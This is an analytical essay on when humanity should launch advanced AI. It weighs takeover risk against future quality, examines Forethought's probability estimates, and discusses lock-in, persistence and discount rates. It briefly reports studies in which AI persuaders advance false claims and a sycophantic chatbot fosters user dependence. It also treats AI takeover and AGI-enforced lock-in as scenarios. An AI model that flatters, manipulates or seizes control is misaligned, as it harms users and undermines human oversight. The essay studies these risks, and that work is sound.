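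Some useful work becomes possible only when AI is nearly as good as a human researcher. A year of delay at that point could be worth far more than a year of delay now, because thousands of AI researchers could use it. MacAskill suggests that donors pay for AI systems to do research on strategy as soon as they are good enough. He also lists ways to lengthen the takeoff, such as keeping people involved in decisions and not pooling different companies' computers. This fits Bostrom's tentative advice to be ready to slow down near the end. Two plans with the same launch date can therefore lead to worlds of different quality, depending on when the delay happens.

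### Whether AI is improving collective reasoning

If the transition is delayed, people will spend the extra years living with increasingly capable AI. Forethought weakly expects wider use of AI to leave the world better prepared, though it also expects more propaganda and misinformation. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about both effects.

Persuasion is the most obvious danger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI changed people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were true, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false ones. When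 the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Covert persuasion by a chatbot seems to work much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. With some of them, it argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

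The hidden approach had few chances to work, because only a third of the people in that group had heard anything about basic income after five weeks. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still never heard about it. A company that wanted to steer public opinion would probably have to do so openly, and people can learn to resist that. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before such conversations helped.

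AI also helps people check facts. On the social network X, users can propose Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts and appear only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI that wrote 1,614 notes over three months. Raters across the political spectrum preferred its notes to human notes on average, although its advantage shrank toward both extremes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from the team that runs the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%, while human raters still decide which notes appear.

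Adding more notes may not reduce misinformation by much. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. But according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), about 80% of a post's engagement has historically come before the note appears. Cutting the remaining 20% by 46% would lower total engagement by only about 9%. Faster AI note writers could make that reduction larger.

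People also ask chatbots whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a test on 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok did about as well as a professional by this measure, but the professionals agreed too rarely for the test to show how often Grok was right.

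Well-designed conversations can improve how people argue. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who first answered an AI's probing questions had better group discussions and understood the other side better. Reflecting alone made people less overconfident but didn't improve the discussion. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party gave people more accurate beliefs about that party's views.

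These benefits may require continued use of the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people believed less misinformation after talking to an AI but didn't get better at spotting it for themselves. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users can do harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering AI became less inclined to make amends and more inclined to depend on it.

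A slower danger is that people start thinking alike. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies finding that AI use makes people's ideas slightly more similar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that scientists who use AI produce and are cited three to five times as much, while science as a whole covers fewer topics. Its own results suggest that AI-written peer reviews are already changing the standards by which reviewers judge papers.

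Individual scientists have little reason to stop using AI in these ways, because they get the benefits while everyone shares the harm. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes modeling in which such uses spread even as they reduce the variety that groups need. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues similarly that people have less incentive to reason through a task as AI gets better at it.

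In these studies, AI helped most when it was designed to make people think or when human raters had the final say. The narrowing of ideas comes from ordinary use, which is likely to grow faster than these designed uses. A planner comparing launch dates also needs to know how people will reason after ten more years with AI, but the longest follow-up in these experiments was ten months. The evidence is too mixed to assume that public reasoning will improve with each year of delay.

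### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's note gives numerical estimates of how all these effects might combine. Its authors, listed in the tables as Mia and Will, imagine that AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they estimate the value of the future if there is no AI takeover, on a scale where a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1.

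They assume that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that to reach one, humanity has to avoid four kinds of failure. First, fewer than 20 people might gain control of almost all resources. Second, a war, pandemic or other catastrophe might end or badly damage civilization. Third, the people in power might have values that would never lead them to a near-best future, even if they reflected well. Fourth, people with good values might stop reflecting too soon, fall for harmful ideas, or fail to reach compromises with others.

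Each probability is conditional on avoiding the failures in the rows above it, so the authors can multiply them together.

| Probability of success | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
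| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

One of the published results is wrong. Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but Forethought's original page gives 0.14. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the lowest values that round to the stated percentages multiply to 0.15. With the corrected figure, Mia's 2035 world is 1.75 times as good as the 2045 world, rather than the 1.93 times given in the note. Will's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.042 rather than the published 0.043, which hardly matters.

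The authors left out a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future after all four successes, because they had no strong opinion about how it varies with the date. They set it to 1 throughout, so the results don't mean that the future would be worth 27% or 7% of the best one. If the factor is the same at every date, it cancels when a planner compares dates. Will's results are about a quarter of Mia's, largely because Will gives some weight to the view that very few people have good enough values, but most of this gap also cancels.

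### Why the middle date scores highest

Mia's reasoning about concentration of power shows how a middle date can be the best. Mia puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, with a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. The chance of an American advantage is 85%, 55% and 35%, and the chance that such an advantage ends in a coup is 22%, 10% and 7%. Multiplying the chance of each advantage by the chance that it leads to extreme concentration or a coup gives the following risks.

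| Source of extreme concentration | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese advantage | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| American advantage | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

Between 2027 and 2035, the American risk falls by more than the Chinese risk rises. After 2035, there is little American risk left to remove, and the Chinese risk keeps growing. (Mia's rounded factor for 2045 implies a total of 25%, slightly lower than these components do.)

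The power factor changes by only a few points, though. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from better values and better reflection. Mia worries about hasty lock-in at the early date. She also thinks a rapid takeoff makes it more likely that power ends up with a group that is small but still above the 20-person limit, perhaps 100 people. Will points out that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that some of them have good enough values.

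Mia and Will give different reasons for the decline after 2035. Mia lowers the chance of good reflection from 55% to 40%, mainly because AI might spread harmful ideas or change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Will barely lowers that chance, but cuts the chance of good enough values by almost a third, partly because China might be in the lead. Will thinks a Chinese lead might even help reflection, since state control of information might protect people from harmful ideas. Both think 2035 is best, but someone who shared Mia's view of values and Will's view of reflection would find a much smaller decline.

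### Adding the risk of takeover

To compare the dates, a planner has to multiply these figures by the probability of avoiding a takeover. Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% in 2027, 20% in 2035 and 10% in 2045. These numbers are invented, but Forethought expects the risk to fall with time. The table uses the recalculated products.

| Date | Risk of takeover | Expected value, Mia | Expected value, Will |
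|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 2035 | 20% | 0.220 | 0.054 |
| 2045 | 10% | 0.141 | 0.038 |

With either author's estimates of value, 2035 is better than 2045, even though its risk of takeover is twice as high. A planner who looked only at that risk would choose 2045. 2035 remains better until its risk reaches about 49% on Mia's figures or 44% on Will's. On Mia's figures, even 2027 is slightly better than 2045.

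The error in the published table affects that last comparison. With a value of 0.157 for the 2045 world, 2045 would rank above 2027 if its risk of takeover were 6% instead of 10%. With the published value of 0.14, it would rank below 2027 even with no risk of takeover.

The estimates also imply much faster changes than the 1% a year in the earlier examples. From 2027 to 2035, the later world improves by 3.3% a year on Mia's estimates and 5.6% on Will's. From 2035 to 2045, it gets worse by 5.6% a year on Mia's and 4.8% on Will's. If the takeover risk falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, the earlier rule implies that humanity should stop waiting in 2035 unless the risk is above about a third.

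Few people would want to accept a one-in-three chance of takeover based on these numbers. They are two people's guesses, and Mia calls several of them "illegible guesses", meaning that the reasoning behind them is hard to spell out. Both people first expected later dates to have the highest value, but changed their minds, partly after thinking harder about China. They also say that 2027 could have come first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. Still, the estimates show that plausible differences in value can outweigh large differences in risk.

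### Arriving late and being delayed

To judge what a delay would achieve, a government considering a pause needs to know how good the future would be if people could launch AI in 2027 but chose to wait until 2045. Forethought asks how good the future is likely to be if AI happens to arrive in 2045, and even a perfect estimate of that wouldn't be enough to judge the effect of choosing to wait.

A hospital's records might show that heart patients who have surgery a year after diagnosis recover better than those who have it within a week, even if waiting doesn't help. The surgeons may operate on the sickest patients first, so the ones who wait were healthier to begin with. A very sick patient who decides to wait a year because of these records may die.

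If AI arrives late because it is hard to improve, takeoff would probably be slow too. Suppose that in worlds where AI is easy to improve, it arrives in 2027, takeoff is sudden, and the future is worth 20. In worlds where AI is hard to improve, it arrives in 2045, takeoff is gradual, and the future is worth 33. Ten points of the difference come from the gradual takeoff and three from the extra years of preparation. If people in an easy world delay the launch until 2045, they gain the three points from preparation, but takeoff is still sudden because AI is still easy to improve, so their future is worth 23.

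Waiting therefore improves the later world by 15%, but comparing the two averages gives 65%. If an immediate launch had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a planner who used the 65% figure would accept a delay that cut the chance to 55%, although a 15% improvement justifies a cut only to 78%.

Each route from date to quality has its own version of this problem.

| Route | If AI happens to arrive late | If people delay a launch |
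|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | Probably slower, because AI is hard to improve | Perhaps no slower, and faster if computing power piles up |
| Philosophy and strategy | More years of work | Similar gains, if people use the time |
| Depth of alignment | The system may come from unfamiliar methods | Researchers may have longer to study the methods they know |
| Chinese influence | Probably greater | Depends on whether China waits too |

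Mia's figures for concentration of power can show how much this matters. Suppose the United States alone delays from 2027 to 2035. As in Mia's estimates, China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 30%, and America's falls from 85% to 55%. But takeoff is still sudden, so the risk of a coup given an American advantage stays at 22% instead of falling to 10%. The total risk of extreme concentration is then 0.30 × 50% + 0.55 × 22%, or about 27%. This is higher than the 24% risk from launching in 2027. Mia's estimate for a world where AI simply arrives in 2035 is lower, at 20%.

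Now suppose that China delays too, so that each country's chance of an advantage stays where it was in 2027, and that the extra years of preparation cut the American risk of a coup from 22% to 16%. The total is about 19%, slightly better than in the world where AI simply arrives in 2035. The same eight years can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on who waits and what they do in the meantime. (A badly run pause could have other side effects as well.)

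Looking only at societies that choose to pause would create a new bias. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI development a good deal. If so, societies that pause would tend to do well afterwards partly because they were already wise, and we shouldn't expect the same result from a reckless society forced to pause.

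Forethought's note is right to condition on the date, because it is for people deciding which timeline to prepare for. A researcher who can't change the date needs to know how valuable it is to prevent a takeover in a world where AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. Preventing a takeover is worth about 30% more in the 2035 world on Mia's figures and about 55% more on Will's, so the researcher should focus on 2027 only if their work would reduce risk by that much more in the 2027 world. A government choosing the date should instead start from the world it is in, specify who would pause and how, and ask which of the four probabilities would change.

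## Judging how long a difference in quality would last

Mia and Will estimated the value of the whole future after each launch date, but many of their reasons concern the first years after launch, such as who holds power and whether people stop reflecting too soon. The value of a better start depends on how long the advantage lasts.

Suppose the future after a launch consists of *H* equally valuable years, and choosing one date over another makes *T* of those years better by a fraction *g*. The whole future is then better by:

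*g* × *T* / *H*

A 20% improvement that lasts for 100 years of a million-year future adds 0.2 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.002%, to the future's total value. If it lasts for all million years, it adds the full 20%. If launching immediately has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a planner could accept a delay that cut the chance to 75% in return for the permanent improvement. She should give up less than 0.002 percentage points for the temporary one.

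The value of a difference in quality depends on the share of the future it covers rather than the number of years it lasts. If civilization lasts only 500 years, a 20% improvement for a century adds 4% to the value of the whole future.

A planner will rarely know whether an improvement would last. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is permanent and a 95% chance that it ends after a century. In the million-year future, it is worth about 1%, or 500 times as much as if it were certain to end after a century. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance of permanence, so she can focus on estimating that chance and ignore whether a temporary advantage would last fifty years or two hundred.

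*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines a feature's *significance* as its average value per unit of time, its *persistence* as how long it lasts, and its *contingency* as the extent to which its value depends on a particular choice. A fair constitution that lasts a million years does not strengthen the case for waiting if an early launch would have led to the same constitution.

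### Ord's graph of value over time

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height is the value of humanity at each moment, so the area under it is the total value of the future. He describes four simple ways to change the curve. An *advancement* slides it left, so humanity reaches every level of value a little sooner. A *speed-up* squeezes it horizontally, as if people achieved in 100 years what would have taken 101. A *gain* lifts the whole curve by a fixed amount, and an *enhancement* stretches it upward by a fixed percentage.

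Each change also has a temporary version, in which the curve later returns to its old course. Ord calls a change *lasting* if its effect continues for at least about a tenth of humanity's future.

The table applies his formulas to a million-year future in which a year today is worth 1, and the value of a year soon rises to 100 and stays there.

| Change | Shape on the graph | Effect on total value |
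|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 10 years, end date fixed | Slides left | +0.001% |
| Advancement of 10 years, end comes 10 years sooner | Slides left, endpoint included | −0.00001% |
| Speed-up of 1%, end date fixed | Squeezed | Almost none |
| Speed-up of 1%, end comes sooner in proportion | Squeezed, endpoint included | −1% |
| Gain of 1 a year | Rises by the same height everywhere | +1% |
| Enhancement of 20% for 100 years of the plateau | Bulges for a century, then rejoins the old curve | +0.002% |
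| Permanent enhancement of 20% | Stretched upward throughout | +20% |

An advancement is worth very little even though it is permanent. Humanity stays ten years ahead of schedule for the rest of its history, but this makes no difference once it reaches the plateau. If the end date is fixed, the only benefit is that humanity spends ten more years on the plateau and ten fewer at today's level. If progress also brings the end forward, for instance because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, humanity just loses ten years at today's level. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the usual case for faster progress is much weaker than it looks, because we know so little about which of these is true. He suggests working on the direction of progress instead.

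A delayed launch that changes nothing else is an advancement in reverse, so the loss is small on this scale, as *Astronomical Waste* found. A delay that produces better institutions could be an enhancement, but only if a world that launched early would never have built them. If it would have built them thirty years later, the benefit lasts only thirty years.

Ord considers this a serious challenge to many supposed enhancements. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. He thinks the best candidates for real enhancements are changes made shortly before a lock-in. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes the test much more easily, because such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, as would a permanent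 enhancement of 1.25%.

### Both worlds have to stay as they are

People who argue that a good change would last usually ask whether anything would undo it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that the worse state would also have to persist if the change didn't happen, a condition he calls *complement persistence*.

Suppose that a late launch gives the world a fair constitution that has a 0.1% chance per century of collapsing, and that an early launch leaves a bad constitution, which people have a 10% chance per century of replacing with a fair one. The expected difference between the two worlds then shrinks by about 10.1% a century, so the late launch's advantage lasts about 1,000 years on average. In a million-year future, a 20% gap in quality that lasts this long is worth about 0.02% of the future's value. A planner who looked only at the late world would expect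 the advantage to last about 100,000 years and would estimate 2%, which is a hundred times too high.

Random change alone doesn't close a gap in quality. In an example from Tarsney, the quality of a society's moral values drifts up or down with equal probability, so a society that starts one step ahead stays one step ahead on average. The gap closes only if something pushes both worlds toward the same level of quality.

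### The case for lock-in

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) answers the objection that the effects of anything short of extinction disappear over time. MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He expects the flux to end because people will gain more control over the future and fewer events will disrupt their plans.

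Rulers have always died, and none could fix the values of the next generation or build institutions certain to carry out their wishes. Advanced AI could change this. A government that wanted a permanent constitution could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI authority over every military and police robot. It could store copies in many places and regularly reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation (most of it probably AI) to agree with them, which would leave nobody to rebel. People might even edit their own minds, as a zealot could do to make his faith immune to evidence.

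New inventions, natural disasters, mistakes and foreign rivals have disrupted most past attempts at control. Once people have discovered nearly everything, new inventions will stop upsetting the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to settle them could keep them.

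A regime that can hold power for ten years may use them to secure twenty more, and those twenty to secure forty, so it doesn't need permanent control at the start. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That is a large claim, but even if it is right, about two-thirds of the variance would remain after this century.

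Lock-in matters to the choice of date only if somebody gains enough control, wants to keep it, and succeeds. It is easy to believe that most rulers would want to keep control, and MacAskill gives many examples, including a thirteenth-century crusade that helped to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect, across Europe by 1350. The launch date must also predictably change what gets locked in, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would halve the value of the future. If it is 30% likely after an early launch and 20% likely after a late one, the late world is about 6% better in expectation.

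### The case for fading

Even large shocks can have little lasting effect. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, studies of bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam found no detectable effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later. Thorstad adds that few events have been shown to have persistent effects. But a city's population tends to recover because the reasons for living there remain, and political values may have no similar tendency to return to what they were. The Second World War also led Japan to embrace democracy, and that change has lasted.

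Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, extends the argument to a billion years. If an effect has a 50% chance of washing out each century, it almost certainly won't last that long. He also tries far more generous numbers, assuming a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values, and after that only a 1% chance per million years of extinction or washout. The chance that the effect then lasts a further billion years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%.

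That figure describes the end of the billion years, but an advantage also counts while it lasts. At a 1% loss per million years, it lasts for about a tenth of the billion years on average, so a 20% gap would be worth about 2%. Schwitzgebel also groups extinction with washout, but extinction ends the future after both launches, so it doesn't reduce the advantage as a share of the whole. If extinction were the only danger, the gap would stay at 20%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on his initial 1% chance of lock-in, which MacAskill would put far higher.

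Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for keeping it low. A rigid system might cope badly with surprises, and creative, intelligent descendants probably wouldn't stay bound to our values. The second reason is convincing for descendants who resemble us, but less so for beings whose makers chose their preferences.

Schwitzgebel's other argument is that nobody can tell which actions would help. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but scares any survivors into cutting existential risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel uses this example to show how easily someone can attach numbers to a story and get an absurd recommendation. The warning also applies to stories about launch dates, especially those that depend on how institutions will behave in the distant future. He accepts that some actions could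 have predictably good or bad effects on balance for about a thousand years, but in a million-year future, a 20% gap of that length changes the total value by only 0.02%.

Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models the same difficulty as a signal that gets noisier the further ahead one predicts. If predictability falls fast enough, a planner should choose based on near-term effects. She can accept this and still believe in lock-in, because she may be sure that some values will last without knowing which launch date favors the better ones.

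Doubts about persistence also affect the survival terms. Forethought estimates a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if none did so, there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Someone who considers all civilizations equally good in expectation might therefore value preventing human extinction about 75% less than she otherwise would.

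This can change which launch date is better. In the earlier choice between launching now and in twenty years, waiting was worthwhile unless it made the later world at least 5.3% worse. If the catastrophe is human extinction and a replacement civilization would recover 75% of the lost value, that threshold falls to about 1.3%. A planner who dismisses differences in quality as unpredictable again faces Barnett's challenge about AI civilizations, because she can't reply that the human civilization would be better.

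### Whether reflection brings worlds together

Reflection is the most hopeful candidate for a force that would make different worlds converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether most powerful people would eventually discover what makes a future good and act on it. Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual and logical errors behind many moral disagreements. They could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the paper thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching a mostly great future this way.

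But politicians today choose advisers who already share their outlook, and even honest advice may not persuade them. The essay compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people refuse to live by them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusion. Even two people who decide that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best.

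Today's agreement is weak evidence against this. Two people who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten meters, whichever directions they walk, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

These are good objections to the idea that everyone will converge on the best future. But the difference in quality between the two launch dates would also disappear if both worlds ended up equally mediocre. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson says MacAskill's idea of lock-in combines two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over and prevents change. In the other, competition in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common. If the second process produced the same values after either launch, values would stop changing, but the launch date would have no lasting effect on them.

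### Better reasoning after the launch

Good reasoning after the transition can favor either an earlier or a later date. People who reason well may make more of a good start, which adds to the value of waiting for one, but they may also repair a bad start, which makes waiting less valuable.

Suppose an early launch puts the world on course for a future worth 20, and a late launch puts it on course for one worth 24. If people correct the world's faults before lock-in, the future is worth 60 in either case, because the years before the correction are too few to matter.

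| Chance of correction after an early launch | Chance of correction after a late launch | Value of early launch | Value of late launch | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 24 | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 42 | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 56 | 56.4 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 50% | 32 | 42 | 31% |
| 50% | 30% | 40 | 34.8 | −13% |

When reasoning improves equally after both launches, the better start matters much less. This could happen if the same AI advisers would correct mistakes in either world. In the fourth row, extra years of preparation make people more willing to question their first decisions, and the late launch gains more from that than from its better start. In the last row, people have grown so used to letting AI think for them by the time of the late launch that they notice fewer faults, so the early launch is better despite its worse start.

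The chance of correction also depends on how soon lock-in comes. If a fault each year has a 3% chance of being corrected and a 7% chance of becoming permanent, correction comes first 30% of the time. Making early laws and treaties temporary might cut the yearly chance of lock-in to 3%, and correction would then come first half the time, even if nobody reasoned any better.

Better advice could also have the opposite effect. Forethought expects that superintelligent advisers will tell people in power how to stay there for as long as they like. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of correction from 3% to 6% but tripled the yearly chance of lock-in from 7% to 21%. Correction would then come first only 22% of the time, and more of the early world's faults would become permanent.

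## Choosing a discount rate and seeing which way it pushes

The rule for choosing among all dates includes a discount rate, *d*, which most of the examples so far set to zero. A planner looking for a better figure will find published rates from 1.4% to 6% a year, but other terms in her formula already account for much of what those rates measure.

### What a discount rate can stand for

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys how economists choose a rate for judging public projects. The usual starting point is the Ramsey equation:

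discount rate on consumption = δ + η × *g*

Here δ is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

Two people can agree on a discount rate but disagree about its components. Among the older estimates that Greaves lists, the economist William Nordhaus reaches 5% from a pure time preference of 1%, growth of 2% and an η of 2. A French government report reaches 4% with no pure time preference. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, reaches 1.4% from a pure time preference of 0.1%, growth of 1.3% and an η of 1.

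The growth part of the Ramsey equation applies to money, whereas conditional value, F, already measures how good the later world is. A proper estimate of F therefore accounts for the fact that a world ten times as rich isn't ten times as good. The equation also works only for projects too small to change the growth rate, and launching superintelligence might multiply that rate.

People also discount a benefit because they may not be around to enjoy it. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, objects that this is a reason to discount for probability, not for time. Someone who expects doctors to find a remedy for radiation can reasonably expect fewer deaths from a leak in 400 years than from one next year, but any deaths that do occur will be just as bad. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts as much as nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit says more than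 a billion, which is too high.) Predictions also don't become less reliable by the same percentage every year, so a constant rate is a poor substitute for estimating the probabilities.

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate against this objection, as an allowance for outcomes the model leaves out. That makes sense for a model in which humanity is certain to survive. But the timing formula already includes a background hazard, so *d* should cover only dangers missing from that hazard. Others defend a small rate because the distant future is so hard to predict. Most of that uncertainty concerns events long after either launch, and is about equally great for both dates.

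| Reason for discounting | Where the timing models already include it | What to add to *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe may come before the launch | Background hazard, *h* | Nothing |
| Catastrophe may come after the launch | Later survival, S2 | Nothing |
| A person may die before the launch | Yearly chance of death, *m*0, in Bostrom's model | Nothing |
| Richer people gain less from an extra dollar | F, or the quality weights, if they measure welfare | Nothing |
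| Later benefits matter less in themselves | Nowhere | The full rate of pure time preference |

Counting the same thing twice can greatly change the best launch date. In the earlier example, with a 0.2% hazard and a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait was 22.5 years. The Stern Review's 0.1% stands for the chance that humanity goes extinct, so a planner who adds it to the hazard counts some of the danger twice. Her best wait drops to 18.8 years. If she adds Nordhaus's full 5%, she launches at once, instead of waiting the 6.4 years that would be best with his 1% rate of pure time preference.

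Parfit also discusses discounting on the grounds that people can invest money they receive early. If a policy will cause genetic deformities in twenty years, a small sum set aside now could grow enough to compensate the victims. That makes the later deformities cheaper to compensate, but no less bad, and the saving is irrelevant if nobody will pay the compensation. A high interest rate is likewise no reason to care less about the people who live after a late launch.

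### Arguments over pure time preference

That leaves pure time preference as the only thing *d* should measure. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later benefits merely because they are later "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination", although he included a rate in some of his calculations. Many economists and most moral philosophers who have written on the subject agree with him. Curing a headache, for example, seems to do the same amount of good whatever year it is.

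Greaves gives two further arguments for a rate of zero. First, suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else would be affected. It seems better for her to live later. But with a pure time preference of 3%, her later life would have to be about twenty times as good to count equally. Second, if the same rate also applies to the past, a death in 1900 was much worse than a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people will make choices that they know they will regret. Someone might choose one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, then wish on Wednesday that he had chosen the two, because Tuesday no longer seems more important.

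The main argument against a zero rate is that it would require too much sacrifice from the present generation. In Ramsey's own illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, people would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for successors who will probably be richer than they are. A long delay before a launch would also require sacrifice, since many people would die before they could benefit.

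Parfit answers that if we believe in a limit on sacrifice, we should apply that limit instead of a discount rate. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one in the distant future, and both would require the same sacrifice. A high enough discount rate would still favor preventing the minor one. A government could apply a limit on sacrifice by refusing to delay a launch for more than, say, ten years. It would then have no reason to prefer a ten-year delay that improves the next few decades over one that brings a larger improvement later.

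A better argument for discounting appeals to special relationships. Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps more about their grandchildren than about people born in a thousand years. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they have neglected such reasons.

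Parfit thinks such reasons might justify some discounting but not a constant rate. We may care more about our children than our grandchildren, but hardly more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth, so the weight we give each generation should stop falling at some point. Special relationships also don't excuse grave harms. For example, a government that expects fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people shouldn't move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims will be foreigners.

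The first of these points implies that delay loses very little value. Suppose the weight given to each year falls by 3% a year for a century and then stays at about 5% of today's weight. In a million-year future of constant quality, the years after the first century contain nearly all the weighted value, and a ten-year delay loses less than 0.02% of the total. If the weights keep falling by 3% a year forever, the same delay loses 26%. Someone who discounts because she cares more about her own family should therefore be nearly as patient as someone who doesn't discount.

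Two other arguments for discounting are weaker. One is that without discounting, an infinite future can have infinite total value, so two such futures can't be compared. But even a tiny positive rate solves this problem, so the argument doesn't support a rate of 1% or 3%. The other is that voters care less about the distant future and a democratic government should respect that. Parfit replies that a majority might also want an aggressive war and care nothing about the foreigners it would kill. Even if a government should obey the majority, it doesn't follow that the majority is right.

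A planner who discounts has a good reason to use a constant rate. Ramsey points out that if people always used a higher rate for the next fifty years than for later ones, people in his day would have compared the years 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, while people in 2000 would have compared them at the high one. A planner whose rate changes like this may choose a launch date and then abandon it. Bostrom compares her to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's behavior. People who felt the same way about a launch might put it off every time the date arrived.

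None of these arguments strongly supports a rate as high as 1% for a planner who judges the whole future impartially. But a person deciding about her own life may simply prefer to have good things sooner. Both need to know how their discount rate changes the best date for the transition.

### Discounting the main example

In the main example, a ten-year delay raises the expected value from 0.180 to 0.238. A discount rate multiplies the late figure by e^(−10*d*).

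| Discount rate | Weight of a future that starts ten years later | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.180 | 0.215 |
| 2.8% | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
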